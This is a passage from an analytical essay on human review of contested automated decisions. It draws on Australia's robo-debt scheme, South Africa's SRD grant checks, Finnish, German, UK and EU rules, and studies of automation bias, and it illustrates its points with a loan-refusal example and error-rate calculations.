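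Outside checks failed too. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised how the scheme operated but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the legislation, and ministers cited his report for years. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the government never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

Court cases finally changed the government's position. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and the department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case. It also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, about averaging. In September that year, he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled a second case, *Amato*, in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income alone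 could not establish a debt.

The government stopped raising debts solely on this basis the same month. It later repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion in debts. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it observed that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes this passage. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct.

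### A different rule for people who complain

For several years, then, Australians with the same kind of debt faced different rules. The tribunal usually tested debts against the statute, but people who paid without going to the tribunal had their debts based on an average. Carney objects that obeying rulings case by case while keeping the policy "rewards the resourceful few at the expense of the vulnerable many". Many recipients assumed the department must be right, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

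A lender can create the same inequality by letting reviewers apply a more generous rule than the software does. Suppose 1,000 applicants score between 590 and 599, and 600 of them have permanent jobs, which the model ignores. The software refuses all 1,000. One hundred ask for a review, and the reviewer approves the 60 who have permanent jobs. The other 540 applicants with permanent jobs have similar scores but get no loan because they didn't ask for a review.

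The lender could answer that they were free to ask. That is fair if everyone knows about the review and can easily use it, and if the refusal letter mentions that a job might matter, but it is a poor answer if the people who ask are mainly those with time, confidence or a lawyer.

Lyons and colleagues report that National Australia Bank objected to human review partly because of "a lack of reproducibility". This concerns people who do complain, since one reviewer might approve the borrower at 592 and another might not.

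Organisations already have ways to reduce such differences, and Lyons and colleagues mention written criteria, training, and panels that decide together. None makes people as consistent as a formula, but consistency is worth having only if the rule is right. Robo-debt's software could have produced the same wrong figure of 2,970 dollars for the casual worker every time. The bank's objection is stronger for loans, where the law doesn't set a single correct answer and two sensible reviewers may disagree about a new job.

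### Bringing the two rules together

The most direct remedy is to change the rule for everyone. If reviewers keep approving people with permanent jobs, the lender can add employment to its model and reconsider old refusals. The 540 would then get their loans without asking. Australia's government did this with its refunds, applying the corrected rule to people who had never complained.

This remedy requires a reason that software can apply. The lender can collect employment data from everybody, but it can't easily write a rule for the applicant who missed two payments because a flood closed her bank branch. Simply lowering the cut-off to 590 would be worse, because it would also admit the 400 applicants without permanent jobs. And an organisation that profits from the old rule may prefer to settle with the few who complain. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 requires the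 new tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and allows a senior panel to issue guidance that other members must take into account. Kyrou thought these changes together would be enough to stop another robo-debt, but he conceded that a department could still avoid a panel ruling by offering to settle.

An organisation could also publish the criteria its reviewers use. If the lender published that a permanent job may outweigh a small shortfall, more of the 540 would know to ask. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. An expert who saw the averaging rule in 2016 could have quickly compared it with the act.

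Publishing the list has drawbacks for a lender. Applicants might exaggerate how permanent their jobs are, so the reviewer would have to check contracts. People who never read the website would still be at a disadvantage. The list can also mislead if reviewers don't follow it, or if they follow it so closely that they consider nothing else.

Finally, reviewers could record their reasons for each approval below the cut-off, which lenders call a low-side override. A log of these overrides lets a manager see whether one reviewer makes twice as many as another, or whether most overrides are based on the same fact. The log would provide the evidence for adding employment to the model.

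Records alone achieve little, however. Tribunal members rejected averaging hundreds of times and gave their reasons, but the department kept using it. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make someone responsible for reading tribunal decisions. The Commission recommended that Services Australia, which took over from Human Services, have a system for identifying significant cases and bringing them to senior officers' attention, and that Social Services have one for informing its secretary.

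The three measures work best together for the lender. It can use the log to find which reasons recur, add those to the model, and cover the rest with the published criteria. Some inequality would remain, because the lender learns of rare circumstances only when somebody describes them.

### Individual justice

Treating people as individuals may lead to some inequality. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), the computer scientist Reuben Binns examines individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with past cases or generalising from them. A statistical model can't do that, because it predicts that a borrower will behave like earlier borrowers with similar files. Adding more data about her only makes the comparison group smaller. If a decision calls for individual justice, a human therefore has to make it.

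Binns does not claim that every decision calls for it, and he recognises that it can conflict with consistency. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, finds a similar tension in legal decisions. Discretion lets officials and judges apply the law sensibly in context, and their rulings can renew the law for later cases. But people associate wide discretion with a greater risk of arbitrary decisions, so legal systems use procedures to control it.

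A deeper objection is that humans generalise too. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that judgments which look individual usually rest on unstated generalisations. The reviewer gives weight to the borrower's new job because she believes that people with permanent jobs tend to repay. If this belief is accurate, the lender could build it into the model. If it is not, the borrower benefits from a prejudice, and the next applicant may suffer from one.

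Schauer's objection works well against a reviewer who is only predicting, but less well when the question isn't a prediction. A repayment rate can't be used to determine whether it would be unjust to make a particular woman repay a benefit debt after her violent partner took the money. Someone has to decide how much the partner's conduct should matter. A person can also notice that a fact is relevant when no one had thought to collect it. This supports human discretion over waivers and hardship claims more than over ordinary credit decisions.

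It does not support what happened in robo-debt. The recipients needed someone to apply the general rule that Parliament had enacted, not individual justice in Binns's sense.

### Where Finland and Germany allow automation

Finland and Germany deal with part of the problem before any review takes place, by limiting which official decisions software may make alone.

Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter would require case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people drew up beforehand from the applicable law. A model whose weights are learned from past cases does not meet this requirement, so a Finnish reviewer should always have a written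 rule to compare with the statute.

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Here, "discretion" means a choice about what to do, such as whether to revoke a licence, and "margin of assessment" means room to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable. Under section 24, an authority that uses automation must also consider relevant facts that the person concerned provides and that the automated process would not have established.

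Section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code permits fully automated benefits decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It repeats the duty in the general administrative procedure law to consider relevant facts that the person provides and the automated process would not pick up.

A ban on automating discretion would not have stopped robo-debt by itself. The Australian act left no discretion over how much a person had earned in a fortnight, so the calculation looked suitable for software, and people had written the averaging rule by hand. The German duty to consider individual facts would have come closer to stopping it. If the casual worker had told a German office that she earned everything in eight fortnights, an official would have had to consider her statement, even without payslips. The duty would not have helped someone who had moved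 house and never received the letter.

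## Which evidence the reviewer may consider

A duty to consider what someone says works only if the reviewer may look beyond the file that the software used. The record consists of the data and documents behind a decision or its review. The reviewer can consider new evidence only if the record is open, because nobody may add to a closed record and she would see only what the software had.

The borrower had already started her permanent job when the lender refused her, but her file doesn't mention it. The reviewer can read her employment contract only if the record is open. On a closed record, the reviewer could correct the entries for missed payments and even make a new decision, but couldn't take the job into account.

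Some rules allow new evidence only under certain conditions. English appeal courts, for example, generally admit it only if it is credible, would probably have affected the result, and could not reasonably have been obtained for the trial. This test suits parties who have already had a full hearing, but an applicant who could only fill in fixed fields on an online form has had no comparable opportunity to present evidence.

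Under American rules on employee health plans, a plan's internal reviewer must consider everything the patient submits, even if the plan didn't have it when it refused the claim. If the patient then goes to court and the judge defers to the plan, the judge usually considers only the file the plan had, so a patient who leaves a specialist's letter out of the internal review may never get to use it.

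Reusing the original file is quick, and it tests the decision the organisation made. If the reviewer overturns a loan refusal on the same file, the lender learns that its software got something wrong. But any errors or gaps in the file also affect the review. Gathering fresh evidence takes longer, and the reviewer may answer a different question, such as whether the borrower is a good risk today. A reversal based on a new document also doesn't show that the software's decision was wrong on the facts it had.

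### South Africa's closed appeals

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults who could not support themselves. It now pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to about 8 million people, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The High Court's judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the social security agency vetted applicants.

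From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software looked for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checked with banks how much money had come into her account that month. If the total exceeded the income threshold, most recently 624 rand, the agency rejected her application.

Both checks were crude. The two sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The bank check treated every deposit as income but, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Down To Earth, a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received for somebody else. Elitsha's *Monumental judgement widens access to SRD grant* describes a woman whose community paid donations for her mother's funeral into her account. The agency soon refused her the grant,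 and she had no chance to explain the money.

She could have appealed online to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but under regulation 6(c) applicants "may not submit any evidence or information" that they had left out of the application. The application form accepted only answers to its own questions, so the tribunal would have seen the same form and the same deposits.

In court, the government conceded that this appeal was too narrow and that appellants should be able to add evidence and have their cases fully reheard. The National Treasury argued that the checks could stay because a wider appeal would correct wrongful exclusions. Judge Twala disagreed, observing that the delay before an appeal would still disadvantage applicants, and people who need money for food this month can't easily wait for a tribunal.

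On 23 January 2025 the judge declared both checks unconstitutional. He allowed new evidence by deleting the word "not" from "may not submit". He also ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments. Without that definition, the bereaved woman could have proved where the deposits came from and still lost, because the tribunal might have counted donations as income.

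The government obtained permission to appeal the ruling in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November. An appeal ordinarily suspends a South African court order, so applicants can't yet rely on the ruling.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners who brought the case argued at the hearing that the database checks had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. These are one side's figures. If the databases are wrong anywhere near a third of the time, it is hard to believe that nearly all appeals fail because nearly all the refusals were correct. A tribunal that can only reread the file behind a refusal has little reason to decide differently.

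### Reuse, verify or ask again

Even with an open record, the reviewer can use the old file. How far she can rely on it depends on the material it contains.

| Material | What the reviewer should do | In the loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | Reuse undisputed entries and verify those that affected the result | Accept the address, check the missed payments |
| Data bought from third parties | Verify with the original source or a document | Ask the bank that reported the payment, not just the credit bureau |
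| Inferred traits | Return to the underlying facts and ask the person | Replace "unemployed", inferred from a blank field, with her answer |
| The person's own statement | Seek it anew, with support where she can reasonably get it | Ask about her job and read the contract |
| Facts that arose after the decision | Record them separately, and use them if the review concerns the present | Note a pay rise she received a week after the refusal |

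Checking every entry in the borrower's file would waste time. If the file has 40 entries and each takes five minutes, the reviewer needs more than three hours. If only three lowered the score, she can check those in 15 minutes. She may miss errors in the other 37, but correcting those is less likely to help the borrower.

Data from outside the organisation deserve more suspicion, because it didn't collect them and may not know how old they are. The South African campaigners cited research from 2021, based on discussions with grant officials, which reported that the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. People there often move in and out of work, so the researchers estimated that about 35 per cent of eligible claimants were being wrongly rejected. The government thought applicants should keep their details in its databases up to date, which Twala called absurd because the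 databases belonged to the government. A lender doesn't own the credit bureau's database, but it chose to rely on that database and can query an entry more easily than a refused applicant can.

False inferences are the easiest errors for a reviewer to carry forward by accident. In the funeral case, as with robo-debt's averages, the figures were accurate but the inference from them was false. A reviewer would have had to ask what the money was for to find the error. Some inferred traits, such as "unreliable", cannot be proved true or false, so the reviewer should set them aside and judge the conduct they were inferred from.

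The person's own statement is often the quickest way to fill a gap, but that person has an interest in the result. The South African regulations allowed the agency to use an applicant's declaration of need alongside the automated checks, but did not explain what should happen if they conflicted. A reviewer needs a rule for how much to rely on such statements. The reviewer could require documents that are easy to get, such as a current employment contract, and accept a plausible statement when documents are hard to get, as with the five-year-old payslips in robo-debt.

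Evidence submitted after a decision may concern facts that existed at the time or facts that arose later. The borrower's contract shows a job she already had, whereas a pay rise after the refusal is a new fact. British tribunals that hear benefit appeals can consider new documents about the period up to the decision but must ignore circumstances that arose afterwards. Australian tribunals conducting merits review usually consider the facts as they stand when the tribunal decides, unless the legislation fixes an earlier date.

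When reviewing a loan refusal, it usually makes sense to consider the applicant's present circumstances, because the applicant wants the money now. A monthly benefit may need separate decisions for past months and for the present. Suppose that in January an agency wrongly refuses a benefit to a woman with no income. She finds work in April, and a reviewer reads her file in June. If the reviewer considers only her present circumstances, she loses three months of payments she should have received.

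Allowing new evidence can also hurt the person who asked for the review. The reviewer may find another missed payment while verifying the first. Before relying on it, the reviewer should show it to the borrower and let her respond. Otherwise the review, like the original decision, will be based on evidence she had no chance to answer.

### British and European guidance

In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) advises organisations to give the reviewer "access to all relevant data and original facts" that the system used. It also advises them to require the reviewer to consider any additional information or evidence from the person affected.

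The regulator uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for what it expects organisations to do to comply with them. Under the draft, an organisation *must* let people put forward their point of view, including information the organisation may have missed, and it *should* have the reviewer consider what people provide. An organisation that collected the borrower's contract and then ignored it would struggle to show that its review was more than token.

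The phrase "original facts" could require a lot of the reviewer. If the software received only the category "unemployed", a reviewer who sees the same category has the system's data but can't see that it came from a blank field. The draft doesn't specify how far back she has to trace the data, or what she should do when another company holds the facts.

The regulator does not appear to have published a final version. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May (ICO, 2026), and a law firm writing on Mondaq expected the final text that summer. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts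 will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

Under the European guidelines of 2017, the evidence also includes any information that the person affected by the decision adds. The European Data Protection Board endorsed these guidelines when it replaced the Article 29 Working Party in May 2018. National authorities have since provided more detail, for example in the Dutch drafts on human intervention and explanation. The British draft is more explicit about the original facts, and it also advises organisations to record how the reviewer carried out the review. Neither the European guidelines nor the British draft tells the reviewer to look for evidence that nobody has offered or explains how to treat facts that arose after the decision.

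The deadline limits how much evidence the reviewer can gather. A British organisation must act on the request within a month, although it can take up to two more months if the case is complex. That is enough time to read an employment contract and call the employer, but perhaps not to resolve a dispute with a credit bureau.

### What the person has to be shown

People can't supply missing information unless they know it is missing. A borrower who is told only about her "payment history" will probably explain her payments and leave out the contract. In the British draft's loan example, the applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also tell her whether another organisation's data influenced the decision.

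She can ask for a copy of her data if the lender doesn't volunteer it. National Law Review's *New ICO Guidance on AI-Assisted SARs* explains that British organisations normally have a month to answer such a request, which is valid even if the person used AI to write it. But someone with six weeks to object could spend most of that time waiting for the data.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) investigated what people would want to know. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. The city had not put the system into use by January 2024.

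Each participant read a fictional letter from the city where their property was. It accused them of renting out the home illegally, warned of a future penalty of up to 21,750 euros, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. The researchers asked participants how they would respond, then showed them an information sheet to see whether they would use it to build their arguments. The sheet covered the system's purpose, its data sources and the factors that had raised the risk score.

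Participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and do something about it. A document alone was not enough. They wanted to discuss it with officials and with outsiders such as legal advisers, and to get support from the authority and from other people in the same position. They also wanted to know who was responsible for what.

The participants were volunteers responding to an imaginary accusation, and several had backgrounds in computer science, engineering or law. A person who has just lost a benefit may have less time and confidence, so the study probably understates how much help some people need. A notice can also invite an explanation without including the information people need to give one. The fictional letter didn't mention the nights of the alleged rental, so an innocent owner couldn't tell whether to look for a booking calendar, a permit or proof that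 she had been at home.

A useful notice would list the entries and inferences that counted against the person. It would also name the important facts the software did not consider, which a standard list of factors leaves out. For the borrower, the most useful information might be that the model doesn't use employment and that a reviewer will read evidence about it.

### Fraud, privacy and trade secrets

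Organisations have reasons to limit both the evidence they admit and the information they disclose. The South African Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method verified income as reliably as the bank check. Twala accepted the need for safeguards but did not accept the claim about the bank check, partly because some applicants share a bank account with relatives or have no account.

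Hearing people's explanations takes staff, however. If 100,000 applicants appealed in one month and each file took 15 minutes, the tribunal would need 25,000 hours, or more than 150 officials working full time for a month. Some of the new evidence would also be false. National Law Review warns organisations that people may use AI to forge identity documents and letters of authority. A reviewer can reduce this risk by confirming a document with whoever issued it, using contact details she found herself. Refusing all new documents would keep out forgeries, but it would also exclude genuine evidence from honest applicants.

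An organisation can usually disclose a suspicious entry without revealing how it detects fraud. The bereaved woman needed to know which deposits counted against her, but not what pattern of deposits triggers an investigation.

Other people's privacy sets a narrower limit. The lender can tell the borrower that one missed payment isn't hers without telling her whose it is. In the Amsterdam scenario, a neighbour might have reported the rental anonymously. The owner needs the dates of the alleged rental more than the neighbour's name, although the name could matter if she believes the neighbour invented the story. The authority could show the reviewer the whole report and give the owner a summary, but she would then have to answer an accusation she can't read in full.

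The evidence she submits can expose other people too. A bank statement that documents the funeral donations also shows the donors' names. She could black out the names, but then the reviewer might not be able to verify who paid.

Trade secrets justify less secrecy when the reviewer considers evidence the model ignored than when the reviewer checks the algorithm, which may require the formula itself. The borrower can send her employment contract without knowing how many points the model deducts for a missed payment. The lender would have to reveal that the model ignores employment, which might interest a competitor, because otherwise she can't tell that she needs a person to read the contract.

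## Whether the reviewer sees and relies on the algorithm's output

The person reviewing the borrower's case has the employment contract. She may also have the score of 592 and the resulting refusal. If she reads those first, she may go through the contract looking for reasons to confirm the result.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. It can lead the reviewer to accept a wrong score despite evidence in the file, or to overlook something the software didn't flag, such as the new job. People can also distrust software too much after seeing it make a mistake. A reviewer who handles only complaints is at some risk of this, because she sees the refusals that went wrong and none of the loans that went well.

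### Four ways to handle the output

| Arrangement | What the reviewer does first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Output first | Reads the score and the refusal | She looks for reasons to agree |
| Output after a recorded view | Reads the evidence and writes down her answer | She clings to her answer, or drops a good one when she sees the score |
| Output withheld | Reads the evidence and decides | She can't use an accurate score or check a faulty one |
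| Output with its factors and known limits | Reads the score with an explanation | The explanation makes a wrong score more convincing |

Showing the reviewer the algorithm's output first is easiest because the lender only has to forward its existing file. The reviewer sees a refusal, a score of 592 and a cut-off of 600. She then reads the complaint and the contract, and confirms or changes the decision.

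In the second arrangement, the reviewer at first gets the application, the corrected payment record and the contract, but not the score. She writes down whether she would lend and why, and the system saves her answer before showing her the score. She may then change her decision if she records a reason. The saved answers also help the lender measure how much she relies on the score. If she first approved 100 borrowers and then refused 45 of them after seeing the score, the score influences her decisions, and her written reasons should show whether the changes were improvements.

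Even if the lender withholds the software's score from the reviewer, she can guess that the software refused the applicant, because people rarely contest approvals. The lender could mix in some approved applications to prevent this, but it would then have to take the complaint letters out of the contested files, and a letter may contain the best evidence. Withholding the score suits a fresh decision but not a complaint about the score itself, because somebody has to look at the score to assess that complaint.

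In the fourth arrangement, the screen shows the score, the two missed payments and short credit history that lowered it, and a warning that the model doesn't use employment. The warning is the most useful part for this borrower, because the reviewer can see from it that her own reading of the borrower's employment can add to the model's assessment. The lender can also combine this arrangement with the second by showing the score and its explanation only after the reviewer has recorded a view.

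### How fingerprint examiners check each other

Forensic laboratories have dealt with a similar problem. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI computer searched its database for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators and returned a list of candidates. An examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, confirmed the match. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to another man.

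The FBI later introduced blind verification for some cases. The second examiner receives the prints without the first examiner's conclusion, notes or markings, compares them herself and records the result. Someone else then compares the two results, and the laboratory has a procedure for resolving disagreements. If the laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first examiner's conclusion, so it may also send prints that the first examiner did not match.

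Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested how much such knowledge matters. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that he had matched in a real case years earlier, and told him that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Only one examiner stood by his earlier match. Three now said that the prints came from different people, and one could not decide. The sample was very small, but four of the five experts departed from their own earlier conclusions.

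Staged disclosure, which forensic scientists call linear sequential unmasking, controls the order in which an examiner receives information. An examiner comparing prints first analyses the one from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. She may revise her first analysis, but only within limits, and she must document any change. This prevents her from finding features in a smudged print just because she has already seen them in the suspect's. In a loan review, the reviewer would read the application and contract, record a provisional answer, and then see the algorithm's score.

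The order in which software lists candidate matches also affects fingerprint examiners' decisions. Dror and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 computer-generated candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. The examiners missed the true match more often in some positions than in others, and they made more false matches near the top of the list. A laboratory can remove this cue by shuffling the list.

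Fingerprint comparison is an imperfect model for lending because it has a correct answer, while two careful loan officers may disagree about how much an applicant's new job should matter without either being wrong. Blind verification also repeats the whole analysis, which is more practical for a laboratory checking a few important prints than for a lender reviewing every contested refusal.

### An experiment with 19,545 college applications

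*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent field test of whether experts follow an algorithm's score. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers at a highly selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models to produce the scores, using the same method but training one on the previous year's applicants and the other on applicants from the previous two years. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the applicants.

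For each application, the researchers chose at random which of two models' scores to show the officers, who didn't know which model it came from. If one model gave an applicant a 5 and the other an 8, the officers were equally likely to see either score. If officers had simply followed the score, the university would have admitted noticeably more of the applicants shown with their higher score.

Applicants were not significantly more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those shown with the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those shown with the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.21, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently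 produce larger effects. With a gap of three points, for example, applicants for whom the first model was more favourable were significantly less likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score.

This result doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. Lee and colleagues calculate that their data rule out an average effect larger than about one percentage point. But so few applicants are admitted that one point would be about a quarter of an applicant's chance of admission. A small effect of the score could matter to a few dozen people without showing up clearly in the statistics.

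The experiment also can't show why the officers weren't swayed. They may have given the scores little weight, or relied on them in general but ignored modest differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus. The score had no cut-off, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. A reviewer at the lender, by contrast, sees a definite refusal that her own employer has already sent out.

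Finally, every officer saw a score, so the experiment did not test what happens when an organisation withholds the output. It also studied decision support, which helps a person make the original decision, rather than the review of a decision that an applicant had contested.

A lender could use this method to test its own reviewers. It would show the reviewer a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. If approvals followed the score shown, the lender would know that its reviewers relied on it too much. The test would not require giving anyone a score from a model the lender knew to be worse.

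### Why other experiments found more reliance

The most encouraging earlier evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the county's software to display wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff followed the software's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They evidently used other information they had about the family. Lee and colleagues also cite a later study of the same county, in which workers' judgment reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of selection for investigation from 20 per cent to 9 per cent.

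Human judgment has also made disparities worse. After Kentucky gave judges recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode the recommendations to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Because the judges were departing from the recommendations, this was not automation bias. An organisation that encourages reviewers to disagree with software therefore has to check whether they do so more often for some groups than for others.

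*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, reports an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions after receiving recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the first system's discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

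In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found even stronger reliance among 528 people who screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not recruiters hiring for their own firms, and the candidates were similarly qualified, so following the recommendation may have seemed harmless.

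Experience reduces reviewers' reliance on wrong suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

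| Study | People and task | Main result | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Officers reading 19,545 college applications | No clear effect of a higher score | Decision support |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff using a faulty risk score | Followed wrong scores less often | Decision support |
| Joint Research Centre | 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending | Followed fair and discriminatory advice equally | Decision support |
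| Wilson and colleagues | 528 people screening CVs | Chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time | Decision support |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | Far less accurate after wrong suggestions | Decision support |
| Dror, Charlton and Péron | 5 fingerprint examiners | 4 of 5 changed their earlier conclusion | Repeat of an earlier human decision |

Differences between the tasks help explain why these results differ. The admissions officers had a vague score, long files and a professional habit of disagreeing, while the radiologists had a specific suggested answer for each image. A contested refusal also comes with a specific answer, which suggests that reliance could be high. However, the complaint gives the reviewer a reason to doubt that answer, which the radiologists did not have. Only an experiment with real complaints could show whether the specific answer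 or the complaint influences reviewers more.

Reliance may also change over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed this. A reviewer may check every score in her first week and hardly any after a year. She may also get worse at deciding without a score once she is used to having one, which Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect. A lender that withholds the output should therefore be careful about appointing reviewers who have spent years reading scores, or at least test them first.

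### Does staging the output help?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, such as having them decide before seeing it. The 199 participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which could be a problem for an organisation whose staff must use them all day.

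Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays and showed them an AI's findings either from the start or only after they had recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

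Staging seems to preserve a reviewer's first view, which helps only if that view is good. An organisation can reduce this risk by sending the file to a second reviewer when the first reviewer's recorded answer and the score disagree. In the loan case, the first reviewer approves the borrower, and the system then shows a score of 592. Because the two disagree, a colleague who has seen neither the approval nor the score reads the contract.

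Explanations are no substitute for staging. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who reads that "two missed payments" lowered the score may find the refusal reasonable and check no further. A statement of what the model leaves out could plausibly help by giving her something to look for, but the experiment did not test such statements.

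### What reliance does to the error rate

The formula for errors after a review can include reliance. In it, *p* is the share of contested refusals that are wrong, and *s* and *f* are the reviewer's chances of overturning a wrong refusal and a correct one. Now suppose that she simply follows the output with probability *r* and decides for herself the rest of the time. She can overturn a refusal only when she decides for herself, so both *s* and *f* shrink by the factor (1 − *r*):

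error after review = *p*[1 − (1 − *r*)*s*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*f*

The reviewer in the earlier example overturned 70 per cent of wrong refusals (*s*) and 10 per cent of correct ones (*f*), which reduced the share of wrong outcomes from 30 to 16 per cent. If she follows the algorithm's output in 60 per cent of cases and judges the rest as before, she overturns only 28 per cent of wrong refusals and 4 per cent of correct ones. The share of wrong outcomes is then 24.4 per cent (0.30 × 0.72 + 0.70 × 0.04). The lender still pays for a full review but gets only 40 per cent of the improvement.

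Reliance on the algorithm's output also limits the damage when reviews introduce more mistakes than they correct. If only 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong, the independent reviewer raises the share of wrong outcomes to 11 per cent, while the reviewer who follows the output 60 per cent of the time raises it to 7.4 per cent. Reviews still reduce errors only when more than 12.5 per cent of the refusals are wrong, because reliance reduces corrections and new mistakes in the same proportion.

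This version of the formula assumes that the reviewer follows right and wrong refusals equally often. The hotline staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong. But Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The next table shows how the results change for the same reviewer and the same pile when the reviewer follows right and wrong refusals at different rates.

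| Follows wrong refusals | Follows correct refusals | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 70% | 10% | 16.0% |
| 60% of the time | 60% of the time | 28% | 4% | 24.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 56% | 2% | 14.6% |
| 80% | 40% | 14% | 6% | 30.0% |

In the third row, the reviewer follows the output mainly when it is right, and she does better than if she had ignored it. In the last row, she follows it mainly when it is wrong, and her new mistakes cancel out her corrections, so the lender ends up with as many errors as it would have had without review. The result depends on which refusals reviewers question, so telling them to rely less on software is too simple.

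### When an accurate score helps

A reviewer can better judge which refusals are likely to be wrong if she sees the score as well as the outcome, which is the same in every contested refusal. If the model is reasonably accurate, a borrower who missed the cut-off by eight points is more likely to have been refused by mistake than one who missed it by 150.

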